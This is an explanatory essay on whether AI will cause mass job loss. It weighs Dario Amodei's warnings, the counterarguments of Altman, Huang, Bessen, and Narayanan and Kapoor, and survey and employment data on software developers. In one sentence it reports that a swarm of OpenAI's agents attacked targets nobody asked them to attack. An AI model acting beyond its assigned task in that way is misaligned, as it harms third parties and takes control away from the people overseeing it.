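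Anthropic's own follow-up suggests the opposite. In a survey launched in April 2026, Anthropic (2026) linked the answers of about 9,700 users to records of up to 20 of each person's Claude sessions, so it didn't have to rely on their memory of how they used Claude. Those who delegated most to Claude expected it to take on more of their tasks over the next year, but they were also the most optimistic about their pay, job security and the meaning of their work. They also felt their skills were becoming more valuable.

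Other surveys are inconclusive. Stack Overflow found that 71 percent of people who use AI daily view it positively, compared with 62 percent of all respondents, but people can view AI positively and still fear losing their jobs to it. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) covered US workers in general and found that the average worker saw a 20 percent chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, whether or not they used it at work.

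The results may be compatible, because the studies measured different things. Krzywdzinski measured how automated a person's workplace was, and Anthropic's 2026 interview analysis measured how exposed the occupation was, neither of which an individual worker controls. The follow-up measured how much work each person chose to hand over. People may therefore be more worried when automation happens around them and more optimistic when they direct it themselves. This is a guess, but it fits both the software developer whose tickets kept getting harder and the engineer who enjoyed trying many ideas at once.

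Optimism could also cause heavy delegation. People who feel secure may hand over more work because they expect to benefit, while frightened people may hold on to their tasks to show that their employer still needs them. Researchers cannot determine from a survey taken at one moment which one leads to the other. They would need to follow the same people as their use of AI changed, or at least compare heavy and light users in the same occupation and at the same career stage. An even better test would be for an employer to give a new AI tool to a randomly chosen half of its teams first and ask all the teams about their jobs before and after that rollout.

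So far, worry rises with AI use between occupations, but not between individuals in the one large sample that matched answers to recorded use. Career stage predicts worry more consistently. Early-career respondents were more worried than senior ones in the December interviews, and in the 2026 follow-up they expressed the most concern about job loss and said that AI could do the largest share of their work. Among interviewees who named someone as benefiting from AI's productivity gains, 60 percent of early-career workers named themselves, compared with 80 percent of senior professionals. Early-career workers' worry may reflect a reasonable judgment of their position more than how often they use AI.

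### Who does not answer

Nearly all of these surveys rely on people who chose to take part. Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). Many programmers now take simple questions to a chatbot instead of the site and are less likely to see the invitation, so the survey may underrepresent AI users. The State of Web Dev AI survey probably overrepresents them. Its organizers warn, in a passage quoted in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey*, that developers who already use and care about AI are more likely to fill out a survey about it.

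Anthropic's samples contain only Claude users, and the December interviews included only people with personal accounts. People who use Claude only through an employer's account may be more likely to say that the employer gets the benefit. Claude inferred people's occupations and career stages from what they mentioned, and could determine career stage for only about half of them. In the follow-up, about 30 percent of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4 percent of US workers. The follow-up also excluded anyone with fewer than five recorded sessions, so someone who tried AI, disliked it and soon stopped would not appear.

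The people AI may have hurt most are the hardest to survey. A programmer who has moved to another trade has little reason to fill out a survey for software developers, and graduates who never found a first job may be missing too, as they are from the national figures on personal fear. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 5 percent of respondents were without work, but its question about a threat to one's "current job" does not fit their situation. Angry people may also be more likely than contented ones to answer, which would push the results the other way, so the surveys do not necessarily understate fear overall. Comparisons between groups within a single survey, such as juniors and seniors, are probably more reliable than any headline percentage, as long as the same kinds of people are missing from both groups.

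## The case for warning early and loudly

The heads of AI companies have much more say in how fast AI develops than most people who fear for their jobs, and Dario Amodei thinks these executives owe everyone else a warning. In May 2025 he told Axios that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent and that the technology's producers "have a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". He wanted AI companies and the government to stop "sugar-coating" the prospect of mass job losses in technology, finance, law and consulting. Other AI executives had told Axios privately that they also feared a surge in job losses, but Amodei said so on the record.

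He was worried about power as well as pay. He said ordinary people in a democracy have leverage because they create economic value, and they could lose that leverage if AI makes their work unnecessary. He suggested a "token tax" that would send perhaps 3 percent of AI companies' revenue from their models to the government to redistribute, and admitted that this was not in his own economic interest. But he said that "the first step is warn".

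### The argument in four steps

Amodei's interviews and essays contain an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. The people who build AI can see where it is heading before others can.
2. Governments take years to respond to something new.
3. Job losses may come too suddenly for anyone to prepare once they begin.
4. A warning that proves wrong does less harm than silence that proves wrong.

In a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that "scaling laws" let his company foresee AI's progress years ahead. AI companies rely on these laws, the finding that AI's general abilities improve predictably as they train it with more computing power. He writes that people who judged AI by what it could do at the time took it for something like the latest consumer app.

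A job forecast depends on more than what AI will be able to do. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* attributes the differences between forecasts to disagreements about how capable AI will become and how quickly it will spread through the economy. AI companies have an advantage in judging capability because they test their models before anyone else sees them. They also know how fast their own sales are growing. But they have no special insight into whether a law firm with better software will hire fewer juniors, which depends on the firm's clients and partners.

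Amodei compares the pace of governments to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. He writes that AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the years that Congress can take to act. Governments can move faster in an emergency, as Congress did when it passed pandemic relief within weeks in March 2020. But people who get relief only after losing their jobs have already missed years in which they might have trained for other work.

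The argument that job losses will be sudden comes mostly from Axios, whose columnists expected business leaders to see the savings from replacing people "almost overnight" and all act at once. This could happen if many firms are waiting for the same models to become good enough. But Amodei himself accepts that some firms will take years to adopt AI, and in the sequence Axios described, employers first leave posts unfilled, which would give at least some notice to anyone watching hiring.

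Amodei's reply to people who accuse AI companies of hype, "Well, what if they're right?", depends on comparing the harm of a needless warning with the harm of failing to warn. Suppose a warning prevents harm B if mass job losses come and does harm C if they don't. If the probability of mass losses is p, warning does more good than harm on average when p is greater than C/(B + C). If B is twenty times C, the warning is worth giving at any probability above 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. If B is only twice C, the probability has to be above one in three.

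This last step matters most because it allows Amodei to be unsure. Someone who sees only a 10 percent chance of mass unemployment can still accept the argument, as long as B is at least nine times C. Sudden losses and slow governments matter mainly because they make silence more harmful. If losses came slowly, people could wait for the statistics and lose little.

But B is only the harm that the warning prevents, which is much smaller than the harm of mass unemployment itself, and is zero if nobody acts on the warning. Amodei told Axios that job loss was not "on people's radar", yet most Americans in Pew's 2024 survey already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. He added a size and a date, which are the hardest things to know. The argument is a good reason to tell people that the danger is serious and that they should prepare, but it doesn't justify any particular number. C also includes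 more than embarrassment, since a false alarm could put students off good careers and make people more likely to ignore the next warning.

### Why Amodei thinks AI differs from earlier machines

Earlier machines destroyed many jobs without causing permanent mass unemployment, so anyone who warns of lasting losses has to explain why AI would be different. Amodei gives his longest explanation in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*.

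He starts with farming. Better plows made farmers more productive and raised their wages. Threshing machines and seed drills then took over whole parts of the job, but farmers could still do more of what remained. If machines do 90 percent of a job, a person who spends all day on the other 10 percent can produce ten times as much. Farm employment collapsed only once machines did nearly everything, and by then people could move to factories and later to offices. About 90 percent of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and a low single-digit percentage do today.

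Amodei would "bet pretty strongly against" AI following this path, partly because it is improving so quickly. Within two years, he writes, AI went from barely completing a line of code to writing all or almost all of the code for some engineers, including some at Anthropic. He concedes that workers and employers might still adjust eventually, so speed alone would only make the transition more painful.

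His argument for lasting losses depends more on AI's breadth. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law need similar general abilities, so graduates could switch fields if a machine took over only one. AI may disrupt all three at once, and it may also be good at the new jobs that would normally replace old ones. Displaced farm workers could take factory jobs because farm machines couldn't do factory work. Amodei calls AI a "general labor substitute for humans", meaning that it replaces people's ability to learn new jobs as well as their current skills.

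He also thinks AI is moving up the range of human ability from the bottom. In programming, Anthropic's models went from mediocre to strong to very strong, and he sees the same progression starting in other white-collar work. If this continues, AI will first displace people with lower general ability in many occupations at once. Retraining helps people who have the wrong skill, but it helps much less if AI can outperform them at almost anything they could learn, which is why Amodei fears a lasting underclass. This account is simplified, though, because some work that requires no degree, such as washing and dressing a frail patient, may be harder for AI than work that requires one.

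Finally, AI companies can quickly fix what their models do badly by collecting tasks that a model fails at and training the next model on them. Early image generators often drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, and many people assumed this weakness was permanent, but it soon went away. People kept doing the farmer's remaining 10 percent for a long time because a threshing machine could not learn to do it.

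Amodei answers several objections. He accepts that firms will adopt AI slowly, so he allows up to five years for job losses even though he expects AI to be capable of most or all jobs much sooner. He thinks moving to physical work would delay job losses only briefly, because AI will speed up the development of robots. He is less certain about jobs that benefit from a human touch, but notes that many people already find AI more patient than a therapist.

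The theory of comparative advantage raises a harder objection. It holds that trade can benefit two parties even if one is better at everything, because each can specialize in what it does relatively well. Amodei replies that wages could still be very low if AI is thousands of times more productive. Suppose an AI system costs $1 an hour to run and handles 100 customer calls in that time. Each call costs one cent, so an employer has no reason to pay an equally good person more than that. But if computing power were so scarce that the same hour of AI time could earn $2,000 elsewhere, using it for calls would cost $20 per call in lost earnings, and a person could make a good living answering them. Lasting job loss therefore depends on computing power becoming cheap and plentiful, as well as on AI becoming capable.

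These arguments are about the future. In the same essay, Amodei agreed with critics that AI was probably not displacing workers yet, and said some of them had overlooked the time range he had given.

### How the warning changed

In May 2025, Axios wrote that AI could "wipe out" half of entry-level white-collar jobs. In January 2026, Amodei used the same figure in *The Adolescence of Technology*, but wrote that AI could "displace" the jobs, and a few pages later that it would take one to five years for them to be "disrupted". A disrupted job may still exist afterwards, so the last version could more easily prove true.

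The deadline, originally May 2030, moved too. In June 2026, 虎嗅's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代：AI指数级增长中的安全红线与文明契约* (2026), a Chinese business news site's summary of a later interview, still gave a range of one to five years, which ends in June 2031, but now for "large numbers" of entry-level white-collar jobs. In November, Puri's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (2026) described the warning as covering "some" of these jobs. Nobody can check a forecast if its five-year period restarts with each interview, though journalists may have introduced some of the vagueness.

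The most discussed change came on May 5, 2026, when Amodei appeared in New York with Jamie Dimon, head of the bank JPMorgan Chase. Amodei said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, "the 10% kind of expands to be 100% of what people do", making them about ten times as productive. This is a version of the Jevons paradox, the idea that making something cheaper can raise total demand for what goes into it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, saw this as a new narrative and suggested that either new evidence had changed Amodei's mind or his earlier warnings had become politically damaging.

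The change was smaller than it looked. Amodei had used the same arithmetic about farmers in January, when he treated it as a stage that ends once machines can do the rest. In May he also warned that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "this big disruption". He said companies could choose to do more with the same staff, but that doing so required creativity. He seems to have left out his January point that AI companies would keep training their models to do the last 10 percent. Someone who heard only the May version would reasonably have come away more hopeful.

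In June, Amodei returned to the darker view in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that there was "a decent possibility" of significant, enduring job loss despite everyone's efforts, and that this may be "an intrinsic property of the technology", because AI broadly replicates human cognition. He denied trying to be a "prophet of doom" and said he wanted governments and businesses to have time to adapt. He also rejected the idea, popular in the industry, that AI needs better marketing, arguing that people worry because the risks are real and that their concern is "democratic accountability working as it should". The essay made a stronger claim than the 2025 interview about how long the losses might last, but it gave no figure for how many jobs would be lost. Anthropic published a policy framework for job displacement alongside it.

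By December, Amodei was linking jobs to the speed of AI's rollout. 格隆汇's *Anthropic CEO：出于就业风险考虑，AI的部署可能需要放缓* (2026), a short item from a Chinese financial news service, reported that he thought deployment might need to slow because of the risk to employment. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026) reported that those risks might constrain how fast companies deploy AI in the US. It is unclear from these accounts whether he was advising a slowdown or predicting one. Either would go further than the 2025 interview, in which he wanted to prepare people for the change and steer it.

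Alongside these remarks, Amodei wrote in a social media post on Sunday, December 6, that neither Anthropic nor the US industry should pause alone, but that they should join a verifiable global pause that included China, according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). He rated the chances as "very low" and added that "we should try".

### Others who warn

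People outside Anthropic have issued similar warnings. In May 2025 Aneesh Raman, chief economic opportunity officer at LinkedIn, wrote in *The New York Times* that AI was breaking "the bottom rungs of the career ladder". According to Axios, his examples were junior software developers, junior paralegals, first-year law associates who once learned the trade by reviewing documents, and young retail staff whose work chatbots were taking over. Raman believed this change had already begun, so his claim is easier to check than Amodei's.

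Steve Bannon, a senior official in Donald Trump's first term and now a podcaster, told Axios that AI would "eviscerate" administrative, managerial and technical jobs for people under 30. He thought nobody was taking this into account and predicted it would be a major issue in the 2028 presidential campaign. Mustafa Suleyman, a Microsoft executive, has also moved from reassuring people to acknowledging substantial job displacement, according to *Stop calling it inevitable*, an opinion piece critical of such warnings.

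Their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests. Suleyman works for a company that sells AI. Bannon is not an AI developer and may have formed his view partly from what developers say, but he has little interest in making Anthropic's products look powerful, so a wish to promote them cannot explain everyone's warnings. Raman's view deserves more weight on hiring because LinkedIn has its own data on job listings and career moves.

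### Building what one warns about

On the day of the interview, Amodei had been on stage promoting his models' ability to write code. *Stop calling it inevitable* calls him "more architect than bystander" of a jobless future. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics accuse Anthropic of "doom marketing".

A company can consistently warn about a product while selling it, as drug makers do when they list side effects on the packet. The more serious charge is that someone who expects harm on this scale should not help to cause it. Amodei acknowledged the tension to Axios, but said that workers were already slightly better off if the company managed to warn them. He also compared AI development to a train that nobody can stop by stepping in front of it, though it may be possible to steer it "10 degrees in a different direction".

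He gave a fuller answer in *The Adolescence of Technology*, arguing that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so "nearly as fast", and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. Refusing would therefore save few jobs and might leave the technology in worse hands. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he added that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits; his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Anthropic's "middle way" is to build carefully, succeed commercially and push competitors to compete on safety.

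"Nearly as fast" implies that one company's absence would cause some delay. In January, Amodei described all his remedies for job loss, including taxes and better data, as ways to buy time. If time is that valuable, even a few months matter, and a leading company that pushes its rivals to move faster may use up more time than its warnings provide. It is hard to measure whether Anthropic has had that effect, but the argument that others would build AI anyway does not rule it out.

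His view of whether AI can be slowed has also shifted. In January he called stopping or substantially slowing it "fundamentally untenable", although he saw room for "slight moderation" if democracies denied China advanced chips. In September he wrote that "we must slow the pace", and in November he disclosed a training delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). His main new reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody asked them to attack.

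He also argued that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. That is a reasonable point about safety research, but it doesn't apply to jobs. Even with weak models, workers could have used the extra time to retrain, and governments to improve unemployment support.

His answer is weakest on sales. Fear of authoritarian countries is a reason to develop powerful AI, and perhaps to supply it to democratic governments. It is a much weaker reason to sell AI quickly to employers who want to cut staff, although rapid adoption may help pay for development. According to 虎嗅, Amodei thinks Anthropic's choice to sell mainly to businesses fits its safety values better than competing for consumers' attention. But businesses also decide whether to replace their workers.

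Amodei partly addressed this in his December remarks on deployment. A developer that believed its own warning could steer customers toward doing more with the same staff, and Amodei says Anthropic tries to do this. He wrote in January that any competitive AI company will have to serve some customers who want to do the same work with fewer people.

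## The case that the warnings overreach

Many people think employers will do more with the same staff without any steering from Anthropic. They include the heads of other technology companies, several economists, and critics who regard talk of mass unemployment as advertising. Their best evidence comes from software development, where AI use is heavy and US employment was higher in February 2026 than before ChatGPT. The argument holds as long as demand for a kind of work grows faster than AI cuts the labor it takes, so it weakens as AI takes over more of each job.

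### Leaders who expect work to change

Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly changed his mind, though his earlier view was already mixed. In January 2025 he said on a podcast that the whole economy would eventually transform, but also that "we always find new jobs" (Fortune, 2025). Later that year he said on his brother's podcast that "a lot of jobs will go away", but that he didn't believe people would ever run out of new things to do. In *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*, Rogelberg (2026) compares that remark with what Altman said a year later.

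On May 26, 2026, Altman told a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference in Sydney by video that he did not expect a "jobs apocalypse". According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to ‘Jobs Apocalypse’* (2026), he thought OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology since 2022 but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. He had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and was "delighted to be wrong".

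His main reason was what he called the "human part" of work. He had let AI answer his Slack and email messages, with a note that the reply came from "Sam's AI", but had gone back to answering some himself because people care about dealing with a person. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), published a month earlier, makes the broader point that a job can survive even if AI can do many of its tasks, because customers may want a human or institutions may require someone to be accountable.

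The email experiment is weak evidence, because people who write to the head of OpenAI want to hear from Altman himself, whereas a customer with a late parcel may not care who finds it. Altman seems to accept this, since he also said that some kinds of work, including customer support, will largely disappear, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says an AI jobs apocalypse is unlikely*. He cited no employment figures in Sydney and said the risk he had warned about "still may" materialize, so the view he withdrew was mostly about timing.

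In August, Altman complained on David Senra's podcast that AI's builders had spent years discussing extinction and disappearing jobs but had not explained well the benefits or how to limit the harms. He would rather describe AI as giving people "more power and personal freedom", and he predicted a boom in small businesses (Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits*). Amodei had rejected this view in June. Altman's complaint is about tone, so it doesn't show that the warnings are inaccurate.

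By October, Altman was telling an interviewer at Stanford's business school that AI would entirely handle "wide swaths" of today's jobs, at least as people do them now, though more slowly than many expect (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his ‘chronic disappointment’ in Gen Z*). So Altman and Amodei both expect AI to take over much of today's work, but they differ over how fast this will happen and whether the people affected will find something else to do.

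Jensen Huang, who runs the AI chipmaker Nvidia, disagrees with Amodei more completely. In July 2026 he called the story that AI destroys jobs "exactly backwards". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks, not jobs*, quotes his reasoning: "The job of a person has a purpose and that purpose has many tasks." A radiologist's purpose is to help diagnose patients, and reading scans is one of the tasks. Huang argues that if AI speeds up the reading, hospitals can work through their backlog of patients and will need more radiologists and nurses to do it.

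The number of practicing US radiologists grew by about 12 percent between 2010 and 2022, despite a famous 2016 prediction that AI would soon outperform them. But much of that growth came before hospitals had useful AI tools, and the number of training places also limits the supply of radiologists.

Huang's distinction explains why a job can survive high exposure, but it doesn't show that fulfilling the job's purpose requires a person. Software could completely fulfill a support agent's purpose of solving customers' problems. In September, Huang called the idea that AI will eliminate all jobs "just nonsense", according to IANS's *AI will not wipe out jobs* (2026). Amodei's warning was narrower, since even at 20 percent unemployment, four in five people in the labor force would still have work.

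David Solomon, the head of Goldman Sachs, points out that US civilian employment has grown 145 percent since 1962, through several waves of new technology. But Joseph Briggs, an economist at the bank, estimates that AI could displace about 15 million US workers, or 9 percent of the workforce, over the next decade. Both can be right, because Solomon is counting total jobs and Briggs is counting people who lose one, including those who later find another.

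### When cheaper work means more workers

Economists often use the Jevons paradox to explain when AI would raise employment. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal after James Watt made steam engines more efficient. Each engine needed less coal for the same work, so steam power became cheaper, and people used so much more of it that total coal use rose. Similarly, if AI makes software cheaper to produce, customers may want so much more of it that developers end up with more work. Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, and Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, both make arguments of this kind.

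Suppose a program takes ten weeks of a developer's time and customers order 100 programs a year. That is 1,000 weeks of work, or 20 developers at 50 weeks each. AI then halves the time to five weeks. If customers still order 100 programs, ten developers are enough. At 150 orders the work needs 15 developers, and at 200 it needs the original 20, so employment rises only if orders more than double.

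In general, if AI removes a share *s* of the labor in each program, output has to grow by a factor of more than 1/(1 − *s*) for employment to rise:

| Share of labor AI removes | Output must grow more than | Developers needed if output triples (20 before AI) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.33 times | 45 |
| 50% | 2 times | 30 |
| 75% | 4 times | 15 |
| 90% | 10 times | 6 |
| 99% | 100 times | fewer than 1 |

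Amodei's May 2026 remark about the last 10 percent of a job corresponds to the 90 percent row. Customers would have to want ten times as much of the work to keep the number of jobs from falling.

Whether labor-saving technology reduces employment depends partly on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. Demand is elastic if a 1 percent price cut raises purchases by more than 1 percent. In the simplest case, labor is the only cost and customers get the whole saving, so halving the labor per order halves the price. With an elasticity of 1.5, orders would rise to about 2.8 times their original level and employment would rise by 41 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, orders would rise by only 41 percent, and employment would fall by 29 percent.

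In practice, the required elasticity of demand is higher. If developers' pay makes up half the price of a program, halving their labor cuts the price by only a quarter, and that cut has to double orders to keep the same number of developers employed. This takes an elasticity of about 2.4. If the software company keeps the saving as profit, the price doesn't fall at all. But AI can also attract customers at the old price by making software better or making new kinds possible.

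Lack of expertise, rather than price, may also hold customers back. In *Jevons’ Paradox and the Fate of Software Developers*, Rutt gives the example of a manufacturer with 50 employees that has never had custom software built because nobody there could specify what it should do or manage the project. Cheaper code won't help that firm unless AI can also specify the software or the firm hires someone who can.

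### What happened to software developers

James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, used this reasoning in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (2026) to explain why three years of AI had not shrunk the software profession. He reports that the US had a record 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out. He measured their productivity by dividing US software output, adjusted for price changes, by the number of developers. Productivity grew by 3.9 percent a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0 percent a year from 2022 to 2025.

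Bessen estimates that software output grew about 9.3 percent a year. Because output grew faster than output per developer, the industry needed more developers. He says productivity had already risen 150 percent since 2003, thanks to advances such as better tools, automated testing and cloud computing, and employment grew throughout. He finds it hard to see why another 50 percent from AI would reduce employment.

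The figures for the recent period are not quite consistent. Output growth of 9.3 percent and productivity growth of 6.0 percent imply about 3 percent more developers a year, but the number of developers rose from 2.1 to 2.5 million in just over three years, which is more than 5 percent a year. The 9.3 percent is probably an average since 2003. If so, output has grown faster than that lately, which would support Bessen's argument. He calls the recent productivity data only suggestive.

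Job titles also complicate employment counts. DeLong notes in *Coding Agents as a Continuation of the Normal Technological Development* that the US had 500,000 computer programmers in 1995, and 250,000 programmers and 2.25 million software developers in 2025. Some of the growth in developer jobs may therefore reflect the decline in programmer jobs. But Lemire (2026) also found in *The data does not show mass unemployment* that developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay was slightly higher.

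Bessen's method can't show how many developers there would have been without AI. Two Federal Reserve economists, Crane and Soto (2026), tried to estimate this in *AI and Coder Employment* for a broader group of occupations that rely on programming, which made up 3.7 percent of US employment. They calculated how many of these "coders" there would be if every industry had kept the same proportion of them on its staff. This keeps a slump in the technology industry from looking like an effect of AI.

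Coder employment kept growing after ChatGPT's release, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than this comparison implies. Over three years, that comes to roughly 500,000 fewer coding jobs than expected. Crane and Soto do not conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs from the economy, since many people who would have been coders will have found other work. The finding also weakens when they define "coder" more narrowly or more broadly, and one statistical test dates the slowdown to June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. A tax change that made software development more expensive also took effect that year.

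Still, their result is compatible with Bessen's, because an occupation can grow yet be smaller than it would have been without AI. Crane and Soto show a similar effect with bank tellers. The number of tellers stayed about flat after 1980 as cash machines spread, but banking grew so much that there would have been far more tellers if they had kept their share of the industry's workforce.

More recent hiring data support the optimists. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that US job postings for software developers rose almost 15 percent between February 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Code, and mid-2026, while postings overall fell 7 percent. But software postings were still 27.5 percent below their pre-pandemic level, and senior roles accounted for 71 percent of the increase in the year to May 2026.

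### Hype and slow adoption

Some critics think the warnings advertise the product. The software engineer Ricardo Pallás argues in *Good Night, and Good Luck* (2026) that AI companies' valuations grow when AI looks more powerful and more dangerous. Scherer (2026), in *The AI Jobpocalypse Isn’t Nigh*, points to the filing for Anthropic's share sale, which values the world's knowledge work at more than $40 trillion a year. Scherer reads this as a claim that AI could do virtually all of that work, though the passage is about making knowledge workers more productive. Motives are a poor guide to whether the warnings overreach, because critics can find a commercial reason for reassurance too. Rogelberg connects the softer statements of Altman and Amodei to their companies' plans to sell shares.

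Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) make a better argument, based on how work gets done, in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*. They look at software because AI is most capable there and adoption has been exceptionally fast. If AI were going to cause mass layoffs once it became good enough, they argue, those layoffs should already be visible in software. They describe knowledge work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Software developers decide what to build, write it, and then check it and answer for the result. AI has reduced the work of writing software but left the deciding and delivering mostly unchanged.

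Their main evidence is research on 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30 percent more releases of finished software. That fits earlier studies, which found that developers spend between 9 and 61 percent of their time coding. If coding takes a quarter of a developer's week, an AI that did it instantly would raise the developer's output by only a third.

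This also means demand doesn't have to grow as much to preserve jobs. If each developer ships 30 percent more, demand for software needs to grow only 30 percent for employment to hold steady.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect other professions to change more slowly than software, because software has very few regulatory barriers. They draw on their earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that societies can control the speed of AI's effects by keeping people accountable through law, policy and shared norms. Liability law and industry-specific rules already do much of this. Even if an AI system could draft every contract tomorrow, law firms would adopt it only as fast as partners, insurers and courts came to trust it.

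They also think companies blame AI for layoffs that have other causes. The payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026 and cited AI, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. New York State asks employers to tick a box on mass-layoff notices if AI is a reason. By late May only one company had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Employers may prefer not to tick it, so the true number is probably higher.

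Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of over 1,000 executives in which 21 percent had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2 percent had made large cuts because of AI they were using. If that is accurate, exaggerated expectations are already leading companies to cut jobs that AI can't yet do. This is the best reason to think overclaiming does harm even if the forecasts eventually come true.

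### If AI moves too fast, or does the rest

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) contrasted Altman's remarks in Sydney with those of Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, who told a Vatican conference the same week that there was "a real possibility that AI will displace human labor at very large scale". People who share Olah's fear can accept everything that happened to software developers up to 2026 and still expect large job losses, because they think AI will improve faster than demand can respond or will eventually do the remaining tasks too.

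Speed matters because employment grows only while output grows faster than productivity. If AI raised developers' productivity growth from 6 to 20 percent a year while software output kept growing at 9.3 percent, the number of developers would fall by about 9 percent a year, or more than 200,000 in the first year. Cheaper software would attract new customers, but output would have to grow as fast as productivity to prevent the decline. Crane and Soto think an elastic response is more likely in the long run than in the short run, because businesses need time to adapt and develop new products. A profession could therefore shrink for several years before demand caught up.

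Demand can also reach a limit. Bessen describes how machines removed most of the labor from making cloth in the 19th century, yet textile employment grew because cheaper cloth sold in much larger amounts. By the mid-20th century people had most of the clothes they wanted, and further price cuts no longer sold much more cloth. Demand for food leveled off sooner, since people can only eat so much. Narayanan and Kapoor think demand for software is nowhere near its limit because almost all mental work can use more software, and they are probably right.

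Much other office work looks more like farming. A household files one tax return a year however cheap filing gets, so if AI halves the labor in each return, there is no obvious source of work to replace the accountants' lost hours. Bessen warns that occupations with less elastic demand may be at risk of substantial losses, so the record of software developers is little guide to what will happen in those occupations. Customer support may soon provide a test. Slok says that call-center employment has held steady or grown as AI has spread, and expects the number of calls to rise as they get cheaper, whereas Altman expects most of this work to disappear.

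The harder objection is that AI may come to do the design and verification too. In that case the demand argument fails quickly. As the table shows, once AI does 99 percent of the work, output has to grow a hundredfold to keep employment level. Bessen accepts that employment could fall if software needed no human labor at all, and claims only that people will be needed to design and verify it in the near future. Amodei thinks this will change, because AI companies train each new model on what the last one did badly.

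Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when AI can make a decision, everyone can have it made cheaply, so it stops giving any company an advantage and people move on to higher-level choices. They expect this to continue indefinitely as software grows more complex. They also argue that law and custom require someone to be accountable for the result, and that this would remain true however capable AI became.

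Narayanan and Kapoor's second answer shows that some people will be needed, but not how many. They compare the future software engineer to a crane operator, who supervises while the machine does the lifting. But one crane operator moves what many laborers once carried, so the comparison supports their case only if builders put up far more buildings. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that today's AI is too unreliable for teams to ship important software they haven't fully tested and understood, but better models could remove this limit.

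The evidence so far favors the skeptics, since eight times as much code produced only 30 percent more releases, but it covers only the agents developers were using at the time. If releases per developer started to catch up with the growth in code, that would be an early sign that AI was also taking over the deciding and checking.

Even if the optimists are right about total employment, some people will lose out. Rutt thinks total employment may rise but says that not every current developer will keep their job and that traditional entry-level work will become scarcer. The new openings at Indeed are mostly for senior people, and *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to make individual engineers' careers rocky even if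 demand for engineers stays healthy.

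## The case for reporting measurements and scenarios instead of predictions

Amodei predicts that AI may destroy jobs faster than people can find new ones, and his critics predict that it won't. Some economists take neither side and publish only measurements and scenarios. The most prominent of them work on the economics team at Anthropic, the company Amodei runs.

One reason for this restraint is that predictions differ so widely. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who projects that AI will raise US productivity by 0.71 percent over ten years, with Anton Korinek, whose scenarios include economic growth of 18 percent a year. The two economists start from different assumptions, so AI Frontiers recommends watching which ones hold in the real economy.

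Economists outside the AI companies also report scenarios and measurements. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) combine faster growth, greater inequality and job displacement into several scenarios and work out what each would mean for federal debt. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), finds that AI's effect on total employment is probably small so far, though AI may be partly why new graduates are struggling.

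### What Anthropic measures

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude in different occupations and industries. It sorts conversations by task and by whether the user delegates the task or works through it with the model. In the 2025 data, about half of the use on Claude's website looked like automation, compared with three quarters of the use through the API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software.

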